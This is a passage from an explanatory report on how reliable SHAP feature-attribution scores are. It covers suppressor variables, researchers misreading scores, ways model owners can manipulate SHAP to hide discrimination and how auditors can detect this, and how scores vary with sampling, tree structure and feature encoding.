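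A stronger reply is that the theorem needs a rich class of models. Someone who knows that the model is linear or a sum of curves can work out from the scores how the output would change. But analysts mostly use SHAP on models that they don't know to have such a simple form. The models in the proof can also be simple. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts the simple functions in its own impossibility result with the complex ones it says Bilodeau and colleagues need, but their theorem needs only two straight pieces outside the range of interest.

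Bilodeau and colleagues offer the most practical reply, which is that anyone who can run the model can test a change by making it and running the model again. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does (it is Lipschitz with K = 1), and an analyst wants to know whether any increase of up to 0.05 in the feature moves the output by 0.01 or more. Five runs, with increases of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, are sure to detect such a move. Any increase that causes it lies within 0.005 of one of these five, so the output in that run must differ from its original value by at least 0.005.

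The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a watermark of ten pixels and with similar limits, about 20,000 runs would detect an effect more than 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. The applicant's question about her debts involves only one feature, so the bank could answer it in a few runs. She usually can't, because she has no access to the model.

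### When the model is right and the reader is wrong

Running the model again shows how its prediction would change, but not whether anything in the world would. This matters even for a linear model that makes perfect predictions. Suppose a warehouse wants to know the weight of some goods, z, but can only weigh them in their crates. The crate weighs n, which has nothing to do with what is inside. The model has two features, the total weight and the weight of the empty crate:

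x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n

Each weight is measured relative to its average, so every mean is zero. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which always equals z. The interventional score of each feature is its coefficient times its value, which gives x₁ for the first feature and −x₂ for the second. The table shows the same goods, with z = 1, in three different crates.

| Crate, n | x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
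|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In the first row, the crate gets a score of −2, twice the size of the prediction. But the crate's weight alone gives no information about the goods, and a heavier crate would not make them lighter. It would not change the prediction either, because x₁ and x₂ would rise together. The score is correct only as a description of the formula. If a clerk changed the entry for x₂ to its average and left x₁ alone, the prediction would rise by 2.

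Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It isn't associated with the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. Conditional scores reduce its credit without removing it. If z and n are independent and both standard normal, the best guess for z is 1.5 when only x₁ = 3 is known, and 0 when only x₂ = 2 is known. The crate's weight adds 0 if it comes first and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 if it comes second, which average to a score of −0.25. The total weight scores 1.25.

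*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to calculate how far a patient's blood pressure is from normal. Age then gets a score, and a doctor may mistake age for a risk factor.

Suppressors also complicate audits for discrimination. A hiring model that uses a protected attribute may be using it to predict performance or to remove its influence from another feature. In the warehouse example, the model subtracts the crate's weight, which makes the prediction statistically independent of that weight. An auditor who saw only the −2 might conclude that the two are related.

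Even when a feature is really associated with the target, changing the feature may not change the target. As Haufe and colleagues note, a model may predict a genetic condition from behavior that the condition causes. Treating the behavior would change the prediction but not the condition. Causal Shapley values are an attempt to build knowledge of cause and effect into the scores, but someone has to supply that knowledge.

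### How far the problem extends

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how a range of methods behave in a noisier version of this problem. The target is −1 or 1. One feature contains the target plus noise, and the other, the suppressor, contains only noise that is correlated with the first feature's noise. In one setting, with a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model gives the suppressor slightly more weight than the informative feature. In others the suppressor can get more than twice the weight, so keeping only the features with the highest scores may not remove it. Interventional and conditional SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score, and counterfactual explanations change its value.

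A few methods gave x₂ a score of exactly zero. The simplest, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. In the warehouse, where the output is z, the crate's weight scores zero and the total weight scores the variance of z. Pattern needs the data as well as the model, because covariance is calculated from data. Its scores also don't describe the formula, since x₂ scores zero even though f subtracts it.

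Pattern works on linear models and describes a whole dataset. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended it to single predictions of other models. Their method, PatternLocal, first obtains a linear approximation of the model around the case, using LIME, KernelSHAP or slopes. It then measures how each feature varies with that approximation among similar records. In their illustration, there are two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance, d:

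x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d

The label is positive when s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best model recovers the signals from the features and multiplies them, (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Its slope with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is almost never zero. In 2,500 simulated records, LIME, KernelSHAP and the plain slope all gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also produced fewer false positives than other methods on artificial images with known correct explanations. But it needs access to the training data and enough records close to the case being explained.

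The standard behind these comparisons is open to dispute. Haufe's group holds that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target on its own. But suppose people fall ill when they have exactly one of two mutations, and half the population carries each mutation, independently of the other. Neither mutation alone is associated with the illness, yet together they determine it, and a method that gave both a score of zero would be useless. Gjølbye and colleagues' example has the same structure. On their own, x₁ and x₂ are no more informative about the label than x₃ is, but Gjølbye and colleagues treat them as correct answers and x₃ as a mistake. Wilming and colleagues call their definition tentative and leave interacting features to future work.

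One could also argue that SHAP is supposed to explain the model, and the warehouse model does use the crate's weight. Removing x₂ would make its predictions worse, so the crate's score would pass common tests of faithfulness. Haufe and colleagues accept that the score reflects the model's formula, but argue that the formula is not enough for what people mostly want from explanations, which is to judge data, make discoveries or choose what to change.

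How often suppressors mislead people in practice is unknown. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study in which SHAP also failed to reject them, warns that the effect is hard to estimate and may differ a great deal between fields. Unlike the crate, real suppressors usually carry some information of their own. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes such features, but their correct score is less clear.

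### Importance without information

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used images to test whether attributions track information about the target at all. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version.

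The networks trained with the useful clue relied on it. Their accuracy, measured as the chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, was 92 per cent on similar data but 79 per cent when the watermark was equally common on both animals. If attributions measured information, the watermarked area should have received much more importance in these networks than in the others. Clark and colleagues compared five methods, including Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the area's share of importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3 per cent. The attributions looked much like the output of a simple filter that detects edges.

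The watermark may have deserved some of its importance even where it was not a clue. It did affect the output of networks that had never seen one in training, since their accuracy fell from 90 to 87 per cent when half of the test pictures had a watermark. The measure of importance also ignored the signs of the scores. Still, a bright watermark on one of these importance maps was hardly any evidence that the network had learned to use it as a clue.

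### Scores as research findings

Researchers also read scores as facts about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME. Of these, 150 used one of the two to explain a model, and most of those 150 had appeared in leading journals. Forty-two per cent of the 150 drew conclusions about the data from the results, for example that a feature has a positive effect on the outcome, or that one feature matters more to it than another. One paper said that its SHAP scores revealed what really drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and that managers should plan their services accordingly.

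To test such claims, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of the features, so they knew each feature's true effect. They trained models on the data and compared the scores with the true effects by sign, by rank and by which features ranked highest. SHAP and LIME scores usually failed to match the true effects, often even in sign, and did worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

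For SHAP, the main reason is the same one that distorted the direction test on trained networks, that a feature with a positive effect gets a negative score when a person's value is below average. Ragodos and colleagues recommend dividing the score by the value's difference from the average, which brings the scores closer to the true effects. This correction is unreliable for people close to the average, because it divides by a number near zero, and it can give the wrong sign when the model is curved. In the quadratic example, it gives 1/2 = 0.5 for a person at x = 2, where the true slope is −2.

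Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. Since no remedy removed the mismatch, Ragodos and colleagues advise researchers to use the scores only to suggest hypotheses, which they should then test by other means. The hotel could, for example, improve the highest-scoring service for only some guests and then compare their satisfaction with that of the others.

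## Can a model's owner make the scores hide what the model relies on?

Researchers have shown that a model's owner can do this. Suppose the bank's model used applicants' ethnicity, and the bank expected an auditor to check that feature's SHAP score. The score depends on the model's outputs for artificial records, in which background data replace some of the applicant's values, and on the background data themselves. The bank may control both. Many of the artificial records are off-distribution, and the bank can change the model's outputs for those without treating any real customer differently, as with the twin models in the coin example. If the bank also supplies the background data, it can choose whom the applicant is compared with.

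### Harmless scores for a discriminatory model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) gave the original demonstration in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They used three public datasets: COMPAS, on 6,172 defendants in Florida and their risk of reoffending; Communities and Crime, on 1,994 places in the United States; and German Credit, on 1,000 loan applicants. For each dataset, they took a model that based its decisions only on race or gender and altered it to make its explanations look harmless. They then counted how often SHAP still ranked that feature first in held-out test cases.

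| Dataset | Deciding feature | Cases where SHAP no longer ranked it first | Real records where the altered model agreed with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 85% | 80% |

As the last column shows, the altered model for Communities and Crime gave a different prediction from the original for a quarter of the real records, so an owner would have had to give up some of the discrimination he wanted to hide. LIME's scores were easier to manipulate. LIME stopped ranking the deciding feature first in 91 to 100 per cent of cases, and the models altered to achieve this agreed with the originals on every real record.

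A variant that used two harmless features instead of one to draw credit away from race kept race out of first place in SHAP's ranking in only 67 per cent of COMPAS cases and 71 per cent of Communities and Crime cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the fixed total of SHAP scores, which tends to spread credit over several features.

An auditor would have gained little by changing SHAP's settings. The alterations worked equally well with 50% fewer or 50% more background points, and even better with a baseline of all zeros. Switching to another tool sometimes helped. Models altered to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, but models altered to mislead SHAP misled LIME with varying success.

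But an auditor could expose these models by comparing outcomes by group, which requires only a list of decisions and each person's race or gender. The original COMPAS model labels every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else, a gap of 100 percentage points. The altered model labels 9 per cent of defendants differently from the original. Even if all of these belonged to the smaller group, the 49 per cent who are not African-American, they would make up only about 18 per cent of that group, and a gap of more than 80 points would remain. For German Credit, the same calculation leaves a gap of at least 35 points between men and women. Both figures assume that the test cases have the same mix of people as the full dataset.

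### The reason for a gap between groups

An auditor who finds a gap between groups may still have to judge whether it is justified. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that admits to a gap but blames it on acceptable features that happen to differ between the groups, such as physical strength, which is correlated with gender.

Suppose a warehouse tests applicants' strength, and 40 per cent of women and 80 per cent of men pass. One model hires everyone who passes. Another ignores the test and gives each woman a 40 per cent chance of a job and each man an 80 per cent chance. To explain the 40-point gap in hiring rates under either model, an auditor computes SHAP scores for the women, using the men as background data, and averages the scores for each feature. These averages sum to the gap.

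| | Model that uses strength | Model that uses gender |
|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 40% | 40% |
| Men hired | 80% | 80% |
| Average score for strength | −40 points | 0 |
| Average score for gender | 0 | −40 points |
| Hired among women who passed | 100% | 40% |
| Hired among men who passed | 100% | 80% |

The SHAP scores can show which model the company uses, even though the overall hiring rates are identical. But a company that uses the second model has a strong reason to distort the scores.

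In the scenario that Laberge and colleagues study, the auditor can run the model and has its predictions for everyone in the company's dataset. For privacy, the company gives her the full records of only a sample of people, and it chooses a sample that favors its case instead of drawing one at random. Giving her a sample looks reasonable because SHAP software often works from one anyway. Some tools in the SHAP library, for example, pick 100 records at random from any larger dataset.

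This manipulation reduced the sensitive feature's score by up to 90 per cent on real datasets without changing the model. In one example, gender had the most negative score of any feature in a model that predicts income, but ranked sixth after the manipulation. The auditor can check the sample by comparing the model's predictions on it with those on the whole dataset, but Laberge and colleagues report that their manipulation stayed undetected. Repeating the calculation does not help either, because running the standard software on the same sample gives the same misleading scores.

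The auditor could make this harder by picking entries at random from the list of predictions she already has and asking for those people's records. The company wouldn't have to reveal any more data than before. She could also run the model on each record to check that it returns the listed prediction. The company could still invent records that pass this check, but it could no longer hide what the model relies on just by selecting real ones.

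She can also compare people who match on the features the company calls acceptable. In the warehouse example, she would look only at applicants who passed the strength test, as in the last two rows of the table. The first model hires all of them, while the second hires the men at twice the rate of the women. This comparison uses only real decisions, so the model's outputs for artificial records can't distort it. It becomes difficult when the company cites many acceptable features, because few women and men will match on all of them.

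Another test is to change only the gender in a real record and run the model again. With the second model, this would change the chance of a job by 40 percentage points. But some changed records may not resemble any real person's, and the company could have built the model to treat those records differently, as Slack and colleagues did in their experiments.

One later attack, from *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026), reduced the score for gender to effectively zero on a diabetes dataset and shrank the gap in reported outcomes from 47 percentage points to about 1, though on credit data it mostly widened a small gap. An auditor who compares outcomes therefore has to check that the company acts on the same predictions it gives her.

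Researchers carried out all of these manipulations in experiments on public data. The experiments show that a company could deceive an auditor this way, but they are not evidence that any company has done so.

### Can an auditor detect the manipulation?

A model altered to mislead SHAP tends to give different outputs for artificial records than for similar real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, use this difference to detect the alteration. The auditor collects realistic records of her own, runs the model on them, and compares its output for each artificial record with its outputs for the nearest real ones. A mismatch is suspicious, for example if the model labels the real neighbors high-risk but the artificial record low-risk. If mismatches are much more common among artificial records than among real ones, someone has probably altered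 the model.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the same three datasets, with three unaltered models and five altered ones for each explanation tool. For SHAP, their measure of mismatch was at most 0.00 for the unaltered models and at least 0.12 for the altered ones, so any cut-off in between flags every altered model and no unaltered one. For LIME, the figures were 0.11 and 0.12, which leaves almost no room for a cut-off. An auditor would also have to choose the cut-off without knowing which models had been altered.

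An auditor can also use the same check to repair an explanation, by discarding the suspicious artificial records, drawing new ones and recomputing the scores. On COMPAS, race then appeared again as an important feature. On German Credit, a measure of how well SHAP's ranking matched the features the model used rose from 0.12 to 0.27, slightly above the 0.24 for the unaltered model.

Realistic records can be expensive to collect, although on COMPAS the detector worked almost as well with a tenth of the data. The method also needs many runs of the model, which may cost money and alert the company to the audit. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test the detector on a company that manipulates only some of its explanations, which is harder to detect. Even correctly detecting manipulation doesn't prove discrimination, because a company might disguise its model to stop competitors from copying it.

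Another defence is to make the artificial records more realistic, for example by taking the missing values from people similar to the case. Carmichael and Scheirer note that this also weakens the attack, but say it is unclear whether the resulting scores keep SHAP's properties.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with the original code and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping each tool would make up for the other's weaknesses. They report that the product resisted the attack better than either score alone. But they tested it only on models altered to mislead LIME or SHAP, not on one altered to mislead the product, a limitation they acknowledge. Multiplying the scores also loses much of their meaning, because the products don't sum to the prediction minus the baseline, and a feature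 with two negative scores gets a positive product, just like one with two positive scores.

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works from predictions the model has already made for real people and uses no artificial records. For each feature, the method fits a function that turns the feature's value into a contribution. The contributions of any subset of features should add up to a good guess at the model's prediction.

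Rawal and colleagues ran ten tests of their method against the attack by Slack and colleagues. Their method ranked the deciding feature first in more than 89 per cent of cases in every test, and in all cases in six of the tests. SHAP and LIME exceeded 5 per cent only once. SHAP did better in the original experiments by Slack and colleagues, where it ranked the deciding feature first in about 15 per cent of cases on two of the three datasets.

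However, the method measures what a feature reveals about the prediction, which may not be what the model uses. In the warehouse example, gender would get some credit even under the model that uses only the strength test, because men are more likely to have passed it. The method therefore can't settle a dispute about why a gap exists. As with the other two defences, its developers tested it on models that use race or gender alone, and an auditor could expose such models by comparing outcomes.

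### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company can also mislead people without tampering with anything. They distinguish settings where everyone has the same goal, such as developers looking for faults in their own model, from those where interests conflict, such as a bank and an applicant it has turned down. If an explanation revealed discrimination, the applicant could use it to contest the decision, so the bank has a reason to give her a different one. People who deal with each other for years can learn whose explanations to trust, but the applicant may get only one, and she has no way to test it.

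Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single correct explanation against which an examiner could check the bank's, because many methods, settings and sets of background data are equally defensible. The bank also has freedom in choosing the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but their SHAP scores differed for a person who got the same prediction from both. A bank could use whichever model gave the scores it preferred, and an examiner would find it hard to show that this was improper.

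An examiner has to run the model even to check whether the explanations have anything to do with it. If she can run it, she can test it for discrimination directly, with data of her own choosing. Bordt and colleagues therefore conclude that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless". Access to the source code and training data would also let her catch outright tampering, but she still could not show that one defensible explanation is more correct than another.

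The argument is convincing for explanations that the company supplies. It does not rule out SHAP scores that the examiner computes herself, and Bordt and colleagues accept that her tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as she designs and runs them. But running the software herself is not enough to protect her, since the models built by Slack and colleagues mislead examiners who do just that. She is safer with tests on real records. Bordt and colleagues say it is an open question how much of what matters legally she can establish just by running the model.

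Many investigators can't run the model. Rawal and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act normally gives authorities access to a high-risk system's datasets, but doesn't normally let them run the system on new records. A common solution is to train a second model to imitate the first, then explain the imitation. Rawal and colleagues did this when they repeated an audit of Amazon's product recommendations that the news organization The Markup had carried out. They built five imitations, which matched Amazon's choices in 69 to 72 per cent of cases. In all five, the most important feature was whether the product was an Amazon brand, but the next most important features differed. Amazon could therefore dispute most of the findings by pointing to another imitation that is just as accurate.

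Customers could instead pool the decisions and explanations they receive. Suppose the bank tells its applicant that her debts score 16 and her job 0, when the correct scores are 10 and 6. The false scores still sum to the required 16, so she can't detect the lie from her own explanation. Another customer has the same debts but 10 years in the job, and his predicted risk is 25, which is 2 points above average. If the bank tells him that his debts score 2 and his job 0, the two customers can see that the bank scored the same debts as 16 for her and 2 for him.

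If they know that the model is linear, they have shown that the bank lied. Otherwise the difference could come from any other feature on which they differ, so they would need to find customers who match on everything except time in the job. If the model has 20 features with two possible values each, the other 19 can combine in 524,288 ways. If 10,000 customers were spread evenly over these combinations, about 98 per cent would have no match. Real customers are not spread evenly, which makes matches more common, but real features usually have more than two values, which makes matches rarer. Even a perfect match might not prove anything, because a feature that affects the prediction can correctly score zero.

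Bordt and colleagues conclude that letting a company use a black-box model also gives it some freedom over how to explain its decisions. Those who find this unacceptable would have to forbid such models and require ones that people can read directly. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they know of no research that has tested this when the owner and the examiner have opposing interests.

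## Would another analyst, tool or data encoding give the same scores?

Two honest analysts can explain the same prediction and get different scores. They may have picked different value functions or compared the applicant with different groups of people. Even if they agree on both, they may draw different samples, run different software, record the features differently or use a method other than SHAP. More computation removes only some of these differences.

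### Which background records the software draws

Running the model on every background record often takes too long. According to the current SHAP documentation, the software still uses at most 100 randomly chosen records by default. This is the limit that Laberge and colleagues describe, and some users may not know about it. CloseChoice (2024) proposed in *improve transparency concerning background samples* that the software warn users whose data exceed the limit.

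In the bank's model, the applicant's score for debts is 0.5 × (50 − average debts), so only the average depends on the sample. Suppose debts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, time in the job has a standard deviation of 5 years, and the two are independent. The average debts of 100 random records will typically be off by 20/√100 = 2 points, which changes the score for debts by 1. The score for time in the job also typically changes by 1.

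| Background records | Typical error in each score | Samples that rank the job above debts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 19% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | Practically none |

The documentation describes 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 records as reasonable choices. With ten records, nearly one in five analysts would tell this applicant that her job counted for more than her debts. The analyst could not detect the error from the total, because the baseline changes along with the scores and together they always sum to 39.

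Analysts can measure this error with a confidence interval because, as Laberge and colleagues note, the estimates are approximately normally distributed in large samples. With 100 records, the 95 per cent interval for the applicant's debts would run from about 8 to 12. Halving its width takes four times as many records. Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a guide from another explanation library, says a couple of hundred records give accurate enough estimates in practice if they represent the data well. But the interval covers only sampling error, so if the two analysts use different value functions, their intervals can both be correct without overlapping.

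### Which groups of features the software tries

Computing a single explanation exactly involves every group of features. With 20 features and 100 background records, that takes 1,048,576 × 100, or about 105 million, runs of the model. KernelSHAP therefore fits its regression to a sample of the groups.

The model x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), where every feature should score 1, gives an example of the error this can cause. A real program would evaluate all the groups of such a small model, but suppose it evaluated only the three single features. Their worths are 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 1, but KernelSHAP forces the scores to sum to 3. The regression spreads the missing 2 points equally over the three features, so x₁ scores too high and x₂ and x₃ score too low. If the program evaluated only the three pairs, x₁ would score too low and the other two too high.

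| Groups evaluated | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Score for x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three single features | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The three pairs | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All six | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃, all three rows would be 1, 1, 1. The regression fits an additive model perfectly, so the program gets the same scores from any selection of groups large enough to determine them. This part of KernelSHAP's error therefore comes from interactions, and an analyst who knows that a model has few interactions can worry less about it. The SHAP library also offers a different sampling method, which its documentation recommends for large background datasets.

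Better algorithms can't always remove the need for sampling. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* reports that theoretical work has confirmed a long-held assumption among practitioners that exact scores are infeasible to compute for many kinds of model. Decision trees are an important exception. A feature that a tree never tests gets no interventional credit from that tree, so the calculation can ignore it. If a tree tests six features, the calculation needs to consider only 64 groups of features, even if the data have hundreds. For a model made of many trees, an analyst can then add up the scores from each tree.

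### The SHAP software against exact scores

Huang and Marques-Silva used this exception to check the SHAP software. They trained a decision tree on each of six public datasets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features, then computed exact scores for 3,200 cases. The exact calculation treated all inputs as equally likely, so they gave the software data sampled in the same way.

The software's scores never matched the exact ones. Since small errors are expected, Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the order of the features, by counting the pairs that SHAP put in the wrong order. The order was fully correct in only 113 cases, or 3.5 per cent. For one dataset with six features, it was correct in 50 of 64 cases, but for four datasets it was never correct. In about 71 per cent of cases, more than four pairs were in the wrong order.

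These errors are less serious than they look. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a random order would get about half of them wrong, whereas SHAP got more than 12 wrong in only 5 per cent of cases. A tiny error can swap two features with equal or nearly equal scores, but such a swap does little harm. Ten features also form only 1,024 groups, and software can evaluate them all, so the errors may have had more to do with the background records or the settings than with KernelSHAP's sampling of groups. The comparison is still a good reason not to read much into the exact order of SHAP scores.

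### Two trees that compute the same function

TreeSHAP doesn't sample groups of features, and its original, path-dependent version doesn't need background data either. When a tree tests a feature whose value is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it. The scores therefore depend on how the tree is built. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two trees that return the same output for every input but get different scores.

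| x₁ | x₂ | Share of records | Output of both trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 33% | 2.03 |
| Positive | Negative | 1% | 2.03 |
| Negative | Positive | 27% | 1 |
| Positive | Positive | 39% | 2 |

The first tree tests x₂, returns 2.03 if it is negative, and tests x₁ only if x₂ is positive. The second tree tests x₁ and then x₂. The case to explain has a negative x₁ and a positive x₂, so both trees return 1.

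When only x₁ is known, the algorithm follows both branches of the first tree, because that tree tests x₂ first. The negative branch, with 34 per cent of the training records, returns 2.03. The other branch then tests x₁, which is negative, and returns 1. The expected output is 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.35. The second tree tests x₁ first, so the algorithm follows only the negative branch. Of the training records there, 55 per cent have a negative x₂ and 45 per cent a positive one, so the expected output is 0.55 × 2.03 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.57. The next table adds the two standard value functions for comparison, counting a feature as known if its sign is known.

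| Known features | First tree | Second tree | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| x₁ | 1.35 | 1.57 | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| x₂ | 1.59 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.59 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for x₁** | −0.490 | −0.287 | −0.395 | −0.382 |
| **Score for x₂** | −0.250 | −0.453 | −0.345 | −0.358 |

For every record of this kind, 27 per cent of the data, the most important feature is x₁ in the first tree and x₂ in the second. Filom and colleagues, who work at a financial company, point out that US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. With trees like these, the first factor listed could depend on how the software happened to arrange the tests.

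As the middle rows show, path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the interventional value in the first tree when only x₁ is known and the conditional value when only x₂ is known. In the second tree it does the reverse. This may explain why researchers have disagreed about which of the two value functions the original TreeSHAP computes. In general it computes neither, and more training data would not bring it closer to either.

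Training algorithms often choose the first test by how much variance in the outcome it leaves unexplained, and here the two choices leave almost the same amount, 0.160 and 0.158. A slightly different training sample could change which test is chosen, so an analyst can't dismiss the example by saying that training would pick the better tree.

The interventional version of TreeSHAP gives both trees the same scores because it depends only on their outputs. But it needs background data, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of background records. Filom and colleagues' algorithm avoids this for models whose trees apply the same test at every node of a level, such as those built by the CatBoost library. It computes interventional scores from numbers already stored in the model, which reflect the whole training set instead of a sample.

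Analysts may use the path-dependent version without meaning to. Since version 0.47, SHAP has by default used the interventional version if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent version if not. So two analysts using the default settings on the same model can get different scores because one left out the optional background data. How much this matters depends on the model and the data. On one dataset, Alibi found that both versions led to "very similar analysis conclusions".

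SHAP scores can have different units for different models, so an analyst who compares two models' scores may be comparing different quantities. For a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, SHAP explains log-odds by default, while for a scikit-learn random forest it explains probabilities. A score of 1 in log-odds would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but a probability of 5 per cent to only about 12 per cent.

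### Grouping ages and races

An analyst has to decide how to record each feature before training a model. Age can be a number or a range such as 30 to 39, and race can have eight categories or two. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how much these choices affect SHAP scores. Their main dataset covered 46,144 people in Virginia in 2018, which they used to predict from eight features whether a person earned more than $50,000. They divided age into ranges of equal width, or into ranges with equal numbers of people, and trained a new XGBoost model for each version.

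The fewer ranges the researchers divided age into, the less important it became. When age had been a person's most important feature, it often fell three to five places, and in some cases its rank changed by as many as 20. The dataset has only eight features, so the ranking must count the separate yes-or-no columns that the researchers made from each category of features such as occupation. Many of those columns probably have scores close to zero, where a small change can shift a feature by many places, so a fall from first to fifth is more worrying than a change of 20 places. The changes also affected people in some age ranges much more than others.

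The average importance of race also fell when Hwang and colleagues kept one racial category and merged all the others, whichever category they kept. Merging the White category with either the Asian or the Black category could bring it close to zero. But the overall average can hide a change in the other direction. With only "Asian" and "everyone else", race was the top feature for far fewer people, but its average score for those few was higher than with the original categories.

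Some of this difference in scores reflects a real difference between the models, not an error in SHAP. A model given only whether someone is over 50 can't use age as much as one given the exact number, so its lower score for age may be correct. But for an auditor, a low score for race could mean either that race hardly affects the predictions or that the way race was categorized hides its effect.

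Hwang and colleagues also give an example in which the model stays the same. They divided age into 12 ranges and replaced one person's age with the median of its range. Age then fell from first place to fifth.

The same thing can happen with the bank's model. Suppose an analyst enters 5 years for everyone who has been in the job for less than 10, and the average stays at 6. The applicant's 3 years become 5, so her score for the job falls from 6 to −2 × (5 − 6) = 2, and her predicted risk falls from 39 to 35. If the bank refuses anyone above 30, it still refuses her. Hwang and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its scores lead to the original decision, so this one would pass their test even though her score for the job has fallen by two thirds.

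When a category is split into several columns, such as "smoker" and "non-smoker" in a medical model, an explanation can also credit more than one column for the same fact. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of all the columns that came from one feature, which gives a single number for race or smoking. However, the program still treats the columns as separate inputs and may combine them into impossible records, such as a person who is both a smoker and a non-smoker.

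Filom and colleagues suggest the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group join one after another. In the earlier example, where the analyst listed the applicant's time in the job in both years and months, the conditional score for debts fell from 9.5 to 8. If years and months form a group, debts join either before both or after both, so their score stays at 9.5. Years and months get 3.25 each, splitting the original 6.5 equally. The analyst still has to decide which features belong together, and another analyst may group them differently.

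### SHAP against other methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees expected methods to agree on which features matter most, their order and the direction of their effects, but not on the exact scores. Scores from different methods are not directly comparable, according to 24 of them.

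Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. Four compare the top few features in two explanations, measuring the share that appear in both explanations and the share that also match in rank, in sign, or in both rank and sign. The other two compare the order of a chosen set of features, one with a standard rank correlation and the other by counting the pairs that are in the same order in both explanations.

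They applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods, using data on defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP, which rely on sampling, until the scores stabilized or with far more samples than usual, so sampling noise alone does not explain the differences.

- **Defendants:** For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation in at least some cases, meaning that they tended to order the features in opposite ways.
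- **News articles:** Of the top 11 words, most pairs of methods had less than a tenth in common at the same rank.
- **Photographs:** LIME and KernelSHAP largely agreed when both scored the same patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the slope methods, scoring single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

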